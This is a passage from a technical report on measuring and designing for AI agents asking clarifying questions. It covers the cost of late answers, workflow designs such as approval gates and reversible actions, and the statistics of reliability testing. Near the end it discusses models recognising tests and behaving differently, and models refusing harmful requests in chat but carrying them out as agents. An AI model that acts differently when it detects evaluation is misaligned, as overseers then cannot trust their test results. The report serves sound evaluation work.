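V(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at point t, V(0) is its value at the start, and C(t) is the share of the agent's steps so far that depend on the missing detail. If 60% of the steps depend on a wrong guess about that detail, the answer is worth at most 40% of its value at the start.

One task was to export data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the user wanted CSV. Without that detail, all three models chose JSON. When the detail came 10% of the way through the task, the agent produced CSV from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, and at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

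The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts, for two kinds of missing information. A "goal" detail concerns what to produce, and an "input" detail concerns which data or files to use.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Given at the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
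| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal had almost all its value 10% of the way through the task and none by 70%. Answers about input details lost value more gradually, perhaps because an agent learns something useful while looking for the right table.

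*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* concludes that any answer given after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but its results do not support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through a task did better than agents that got none, by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs. The conclusion probably fails here because the paper's formula assumes an agent can't undo its steps, whereas a coding agent can rewrite a file. The clearest case of a harmful late answer is the fall from 33% to 25% for inputs on MCP-Atlas, a difference of about two of 28 combinations of task and model.

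The study also recorded when agents chose to ask questions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and first did so 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and first did so at 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did not ask in any of its 100 sessions, even though the instructions warned that the task might be missing critical information and told models to use a tool to ask for it. Because of those instructions, these rates are not evidence of unprompted asking.

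Both averages are late by the standard of the MCP-Atlas goal tasks. On the office tasks, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference. The agents solved between 8% and 12% of the tasks regardless of when they got the answer, and 12% without it. Most of those tasks were too hard for them. The evidence for settling the goal within the first few steps therefore comes mainly from short tasks with software tools, though doing so has little downside elsewhere.

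### Designs that depend less on the agent

Giving an agent a way to reach the user achieves little by itself. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 rarely used a tool for messaging the user unless the system prompt told it to. A developer who needs the agent to ask questions can either have the surrounding software ensure that it asks or reduce the harm from a wrong guess.

Some invented numbers help to compare the choices. As before, 200 of 1,000 tasks have a gap, and the agent on its own asks in 60% of those and in 10% of the rest. A question takes three minutes, and a missed gap leads to a wrong guess half the time. The gap detector is a second model that has the same error rates as the agent but makes its mistakes independently. The compulsory stage asks the user a question on every task and uncovers 90% of the gaps.

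| Design | Questions | Missed gaps | Hours lost if a wrong guess costs 1 hour | Hours lost if it costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never asks | 0 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Agent decides | 200 | 80 | 50 | 410 |
| Agent and gap detector | 320 | 32 | 32 | 176 |
| Compulsory question stage | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 150 |

When a wrong guess wastes an hour, a compulsory stage takes more time overall than relying on the agent's own judgment. It takes less time than the agent's judgment once a wrong guess wastes more than 80 minutes, and less than the gap detector once a wrong guess wastes just under six hours.

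The program around the model can enforce a question stage by keeping the editing tools switched off until the user has answered the agent's questions, so the stage doesn't depend on the model's inclination to ask. For hard tasks, Anthropic recommends a looser version, in which the user has Fable 5 scope the work and ask clarifying questions before it starts. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, advises users to say what "done" looks like and when they want the model to stop and ask, which helps only as far as the model complies.

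A compulsory question stage doesn't help a model that asks poor questions, as GPT-4o-mini did when forced to ask in *InteractComp*. It also comes too early to catch gaps that appear during the work, as most of those in HiL-Bench do. The builder can let the agent read everything before this stage but not change anything. A user who doesn't know the material can also ask for what Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* calls a "blind spot pass". In the guide's example, someone adding a login provider to unfamiliar code asks the model to find what they have failed to consider.

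**A required form** means the model doesn't have to decide whether to ask, because ordinary software can refuse to start a task while a field is empty. The four kinds of missing information in LHAW would make reasonable fields: the goal (what to produce), the constraints (what counts as a "top" customer), the inputs (which dataset is the "latest") and the context (which team should get the report, and by email or chat). A form suits recurring work, such as refunds, where the builder already knows the agent needs to be told which card to use. A fixed list of fields won't stay right for long on planning tasks, where the value of one fact depends on the others.

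People also fill in forms vaguely, and Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could cause agents more trouble than a missing detail. Phrases like "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail could be easier to notice. An entry like "the usual folder" may therefore be worse than a blank, so the fields should offer a list of real folders where possible.

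**A separate gap detector** is the two-agent design that performed nearly as well on shortened bug reports as an agent with full information, but added needless questions on short programs. The table overstates its benefit. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of gaps catch 84% together (1 − 0.4²), but two language models are likely to miss many of the same gaps, particularly if they are copies of one model. At worst, the second model finds nothing new and the builder pays for both. Needless questions also accumulate. If each model asks them on 10% of complete tasks and the two err independently, the pair asks them on 19%.

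**Stated assumptions** replace the question with a sentence the user can check, such as "I took 'quarter' to mean the fiscal quarter." The agent does not have to wait for a reply, and the method suits cases where q is small or nobody is there to answer. However, an agent can report only the assumptions it knows it has made, and in Fang and colleagues' test Claude Code seldom explained what a request had left open. The user should also see the assumptions before the work starts, because a tired reviewer may skim a finished report.

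**Reversible actions** lower W rather than making the agent ask more often. The agent works on a copy of the code, saves emails as drafts, and moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. This moves a workflow from the table's last column towards the one before it, where the choice between the other designs matters much less. It also makes some questions unnecessary, because with a lower W a guess has to be more doubtful before asking is worthwhile.

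The software can require approval for every irreversible action. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 100 calls on a task would have a 55% chance of needing approval at least once. They probably cluster in certain jobs, though, so many agents would seldom stop. An approval step only catches a wrong guess if the person can see it. Someone asked only "Send this email?" could easily miss a mistake in the attached figures, so the request should show the assumptions behind the action as well as the action itself.

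## How to measure whether a model reliably asks

To choose a workflow design, a team needs to know how often its agent asks when a request has a gap, and how often it interrupts someone whose request was complete. These rates vary so much between models and tasks that the team has to measure both with its own agent and requests. Existing studies offer many methods it can borrow.

| Study | What the model reads about asking | Who answers | Complete requests included? | Runs per task | What the researchers score or count |
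|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench | Nothing | Nobody | No | 1 | Quality of the question |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Ambig-SWE (test of when to ask) | An instruction to ask if details are missing, in three strengths | GPT-4o | Yes | 1 | Any question in the first three turns |
| Trinh and colleagues, HiL-Bench | An instruction to ask when stuck | Llama 3.3 70B | Only to check that models can solve the tasks | 3 | Questions on target, finished tasks |
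| *InteractComp* | A list of actions that includes asking, and a warning about gaps | GPT-4o | Only to check that models can solve the tasks | 3 | Correct answers |
| Tao and colleagues, DiscoBench | An instruction to ask if searching does not settle the answer | Gemini 3 Flash | As clear steps within each question | 1 | Correct answers, questions at unclear steps |
| Pu and colleagues, LHAW | A tool for asking | A language model | Only as a baseline for success | 3 | Success, how often the agent asks |
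| Thinkingbox | Policies that require some confirmations | A language model | Not separated | 20 | Final records |
| Anthropic's study of Claude Code | Depends on the user's settings | Real users | Not separated | 1 | Turns that end in a question |

HumanAgencyBench is the only controlled test in this report in which the model reads nothing about asking questions, but it doesn't penalize a model for asking every time. Ambig-SWE and DiscoBench can detect needless questions, but only from models instructed to ask. Thinkingbox repeats each task 20 times but doesn't score the questions. A test of reliable, unprompted asking needs to avoid mentioning questions to the model, detect needless ones, and repeat each task.

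### Defining a question and an opportunity

The team first needs a rule for what counts as asking. A workable rule is that the question must be about the missing detail and come before the agent does anything that depends on it. It also helps to record whether an agent that didn't ask stated its assumption, as *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* does.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a simpler cutoff and counted only questions in the first three turns, because models rarely recover if they fail to engage early. This cutoff can penalise models for exploring the code before they ask, which is a good habit. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 explored first and then asked only about what it couldn't find in the code. It got nearly as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

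An opportunity to ask is a request that lacks an essential detail only the user can supply. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, separates details the agent can work out from the user's history from those only the user knows. Without this distinction, a tester would count an agent that sensibly looked up an address as having failed to ask for it. By default, agents asked for at most 44.3% of the details only the user knew, and 60% to 77% of their questions were necessary.

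### Pairing each incomplete request with a complete twin

The team writes two versions of each request, identical except that one leaves out a detail the model needs. The incomplete version tests whether the model fails to ask a necessary question, and the complete version tests whether it asks an unnecessary one. Both should be about equally long and equally technical, or the model may learn to recognize incomplete requests by their appearance. The shortened issues in Ambig-SWE have this weakness. One solution is to replace the missing detail with an irrelevant one of similar length.

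Twins also prevent the easy mistake of judging the value of questions from ordinary records by comparing runs with a question to runs without one. Questions could look harmful in that comparison simply because agents ask more often on tasks that are hard for other reasons. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents looking up information asked a question in 7.5% of cases when they also failed the task with its original, complete request, and in 2.9% when they succeeded with it.

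The team should also count the questions in each run. *Asking What Matters* found that coding agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. A small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

### Saying nothing about questions, then adding controls

In the main condition, the instructions don't mention questions. The agent must still be able to ask, so the software should treat any question in an ordinary reply as a message to the user and return an answer. The team then repeats the test with a tool for asking, with permission to ask, and with an instruction to ask. If the instruction raises the rate of asking from 40% to 98%, adding a sentence to the system prompt may be enough. If the rate stays low, the agent probably isn't noticing the gaps.

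Vijayvargiya and colleagues published both error rates for three strengths of instruction. Each cell shows misses, then false alarms.

| Model | Neutral instruction | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44%, 8% | 42%, 10% | 18%, 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81%, 0% | 9%, 24% | 10%, 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97%, 0% | 90%, 2% | 66%, 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31%, 30% | 83%, 8% | 94%, 4% |
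| Llama 3.1 70B | 57%, 46% | 9%, 95% | 6%, 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

The same change of wording made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask far more and DeepSeek-V2 far less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. So a tester can't infer how a model behaves under one instruction from its results under another, let alone how it behaves with no instruction.

Asking more questions does not always improve results, so the team should score the finished task separately. When Tao and colleagues added a warning about ambiguity, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 0.58 to 1.05 questions per task, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. The team also needs a rule for runs that never finish. A usage-policy filter blocked GPT-5.4 on 37 of the 211 DiscoBench questions under the ordinary prompt and left only 62 valid runs under the prompt with the warning. Counting the blocked runs as misses would have attributed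 the filter's effect to the model. Tao and colleagues excluded GPT-5.4 from their later analysis.

### Repeating and varying the requests

Running each request several times shows whether a model that misses a gap always misses it, and how much a ranking depends on luck. *InteractComp* ran its main test three times and compared the rankings of the 17 models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between 0.43 and 0.60. Ignoring ties, any two rankings agreed on which model was better for only 71% to 80% of model pairs.

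Besides repeating requests word for word, the team should reword them, place them in longer messages, and test the agent with the tools and system prompt it will have when deployed. Some of the gaps should come up late in a long session. The user's manner can also affect how often agents ask. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that required an action, agents asked something in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the work first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Most questions in the first group were requests for confirmation, which a test of clarifying questions should count separately.

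### Checking the judge and the simulated user

A language model usually judges whether each question was about the gap, and its mistakes limit what the test can show. The HiL-Bench judge rejected 9% of valid questions, so a model that asked a valid question every time would still appear to miss 9% of gaps. People also rejected 3% of the questions the judge accepted. A team that wants to claim that a model asks 99% of the time should therefore have people read a sample of the apparent successes and every apparent miss, which is manageable if misses are rare.

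The simulated user needs a similar check, since simulated users tend to volunteer more information than real ones. For *InteractComp*, two people answered 100 of the agents' questions using the same hidden facts as GPT-4o, which played the user. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.76 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers consider the simulated user acceptable for a controlled test but not a replacement for real users.

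*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises against using a judge from the same family as the tested model, because models tend to favour output like their own. It also says testers should record the system's name and version, any extra training, how they accessed it, its settings and tools, and its compute limits. If any of these changes, the old result no longer describes the agent in use, so the team should rerun the test with each new version of the model.

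### How many opportunities a claim needs

Suppose a model asks at every one of n independent opportunities. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 30 opportunities without a miss is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. To claim that a model asks at least 95% of the time, a team needs 59 opportunities without a miss, and to claim 99% it needs 299. If the model misses once, the 99% claim requires 473 opportunities, and if it misses twice, 628.

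The 300 requests have to be different, because a model might always ask about a missing delivery address but never about a missing date. If it asks in all 300 runs of one request, the team has good evidence that it asks at least 99% of the time for that request. For other requests, those runs are a sample of one, and with n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on how often the model fails to ask.

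Most tests fall somewhere in between, with several runs of each of many requests. If there are r runs per request, they are worth roughly this many independent runs:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the runs of one request are. It is 0 if the choice of request makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a request have the same outcome. Running each of 60 requests five times gives as much information as 300 independent runs if ρ is 0, but only as much as 60 if ρ is 1. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of 100 sessions. The margin of error would be about ten points if the sessions were independent, but they covered only seven tasks, so it could be several times as large.

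A team limited to 300 runs gets the tightest bound by running 300 requests once each. Repeating requests is still useful because it shows which ones the agent always misses, and a developer can often fix those.

### A worked evaluation

A hypothetical company wants an agent to order office supplies from emails. The team expects four kinds of problem in the requests: a missing quantity, a missing delivery office, a product name that fits two items, and two conflicting delivery dates. It writes 60 requests with each kind of problem, writes a complete version of each request, and runs them all five times without mentioning questions to the agent. Before starting, the team decides to rely on the agent only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that the agent asks at least 95% of the time for each kind of problem and interrupts no more than 10% of complete requests with a question.

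| Gap | Misses in 300 runs | Requests with at least one miss, out of 60 | Asks at least this often (95% confidence) | False alarms in 300 runs on complete twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0 (0%) | 0 | 95.1% | 6 (2%) |
| Delivery office | 3 (1%) | 1 | 92.3% | 8 (2.7%) |
| Product name | 24 (8%) | 8 | 87.6% | 12 (4%) |
| Conflicting dates | 105 (35%) | 25 | 55.6% | 22 (7.3%) |

Overall, the agent missed the gap in 132 of 1,200 runs, or 11%, and raised a false alarm in 48 of 1,200, or 4%. The miss rate ranged from 0% to 35% across the four situations, so the overall 11% describes none of them well.

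For the conflicting dates, the agent missed 15 requests in all five runs, missed ten in three of the five, and never missed the other 35. Treating the 300 runs as independent would give a 95% interval of 30% to 40% for the miss rate. The team instead accounts for the grouping of runs by request. It calculates a miss rate for each of the 60 requests and takes the standard deviation of those rates, which is 0.437. The standard error is then 0.437/√60, or 0.056. The resulting 95% interval is 24% to 46%, about twice as wide and roughly as precise as 72 independent runs would give.

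This method is unreliable when misses are very rare. For quantities and delivery offices, the team therefore counts requests instead, treating a request as failed if any of its five runs was a miss. This can only overstate the miss rate, so the resulting upper bound is conservative. With one failed request out of 60, the miss rate could be as high as 7.7%.

The agent meets the standard for false alarms. They fell on 24 of the 240 complete requests, two runs each, and the upper bound on their rate is 5.3%. The agent meets the standard for misses only on the quantity requests. Its result on the delivery-office requests is good but doesn't yet prove that it meets the standard. A fresh set of 93 requests with a miss on no more than one would prove it. The agent clearly fails on conflicting dates, and it has ignored some of these conflicts every time, so the company should use ordinary software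 to compare the dates before the agent sees the email.

Testing four situations doesn't require a stricter standard, because an agent has to pass all of them. An unreliable agent could pass only by getting lucky in its worst situation, which has at most about a 5% chance of happening. The 35% estimate may be inaccurate, though, because the worst of several results is usually partly bad luck. The team should use new requests if it wants an accurate figure.

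### Which figure to use

The agent asked in at least one of five runs on 45 of the 60 requests with conflicting dates (75%). An evaluator would want this figure if the behaviour were dangerous. The agent asked in all five runs on 35 of the 60 (58%), which is its pass^5.

The average rate, 65% here and 89% across all four situations, is the most useful for comparing models. The team should give both models the same requests and compare the results request by request, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The average also depends on the mix of requests. If 50% of the company's incomplete emails lacked a quantity, 30% lacked an office, 18% lacked an exact product and only 2% had conflicting dates, the expected miss rate would fall from 11% to 2.4% with no change in the agent.

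To decide whether to rely on the agent, the company needs the lower bound in the worst situation, which is 56%. A manager who sees only the 2.4% might reasonably approve the agent and then find that conflicting dates regularly lead to late deliveries. The company can decide to tolerate this because such emails are rare and late deliveries cost little, but it should know about the problem when it decides.

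### Asking too little and too much

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use an ideal band for tendencies that can be too weak or too strong. The band can be wide or narrow depending on the task. In their example, a system that prefers red things to blue ones has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

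The chance of success falls to about 0.5 at either edge of the band. GPT-4.1 estimates the edges for each task from written guidelines. The researchers then run a model on about 250 tasks and find the strength of the tendency, θ, that makes its successes and failures most probable. They use easy tasks so that a failure is more likely to reflect the tendency than a lack of ability.

They tested the method by prompting twelve models towards or away from each tendency by set amounts. In most cases the estimates closely matched those amounts, with correlations of 0.9 or more, though GPT-4o reached only 0.60 on introversion. They also predicted which tasks models would get right on six existing benchmarks. Using propensities as well as capabilities improved predictions on benchmarks the predictor had not seen, but only by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not clearly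 improve predictions on new tasks from benchmarks the predictor had already seen.

A single score on a scale of readiness to ask would not show whether the agent can tell vague requests from complete ones. A stronger instruction made Llama 3.1 readier to ask, cutting its miss rate from 57% to 9%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 46% to 95%. No level of readiness would have made it reliable. A team is better off reporting both rates directly, at least until someone builds and tests a scale for asking.

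### Whether the test reflects real use

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that many tests of models' tendencies provide little evidence of how agents behave. In these tests, the tester describes a situation to a language model in a few sentences and asks what it would do. To draw conclusions about agents from the answers, the tester has to assume that the model would behave similarly with tools and a harness, and that its behaviour in a few situations carries over to many others.

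Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider the first assumption especially doubtful. A questionnaire states the important facts and usually offers a few fixed answers. An agent may have to find those facts among emails and files, and it builds up its own actions over many steps, adapting to what happens. The harness also changes how the model plans and what it remembers. In experiments they cite, models refused harmful requests in chat but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. They call the evidence preliminary, and accept that a well-designed questionnaire might be valid for narrow risks in chat.

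The criticism would apply fully to a test that asked a model, "Would you check with the user if an order had two delivery dates?" It applies less to the tests in this field, which mostly count the questions models actually ask. Asking is also a much narrower tendency than "safety" and easier to recognise. But a high score on HumanAgencyBench, where the model answers a single chat message, is weak evidence that the same model will ask questions halfway through a coding task.

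The second assumption is a problem even for the office-supplies test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a few tests can show that a car is safe to drive because it will behave much the same elsewhere, but nobody can assume this of a language model. The 95.1% bound for missing quantities applies to emails like the 60 in the test, so it doesn't cover voice messages if the company starts accepting orders that way.

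Their main remedy is to test agents in realistic settings. They also suggest trying the test on models whose tendencies are already known. To check a test of asking, a developer could train one copy of a model to ask about every gap, another to ask about half and a third to ask about none. If the test doesn't distinguish the three copies in several harnesses, the developer should not trust it on a model whose tendency is unknown.

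As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge, this check can also fail because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. A request with one obvious missing detail could look like a test, so the model might ask when it would otherwise have guessed. A model has less reason to hide a habit of guessing than a dangerous goal, but training on public tests with missing details could teach it to ask only when a request resembles those tests.

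The team can make the model less likely to recognise a test by basing the test items on real requests and mixing them into ordinary work. It can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare how often the model asks questions when those remarks appear and when they don't. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The most direct check is to have people read, with users' permission, a random sample of real runs in which the agent asked nothing, and mark those where it should have asked. If they marked none of 300 such runs from different users and tasks, the team could be 95% confident that the agent should have asked in at most about 1% of silent runs. Because the runs are real work, it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test.
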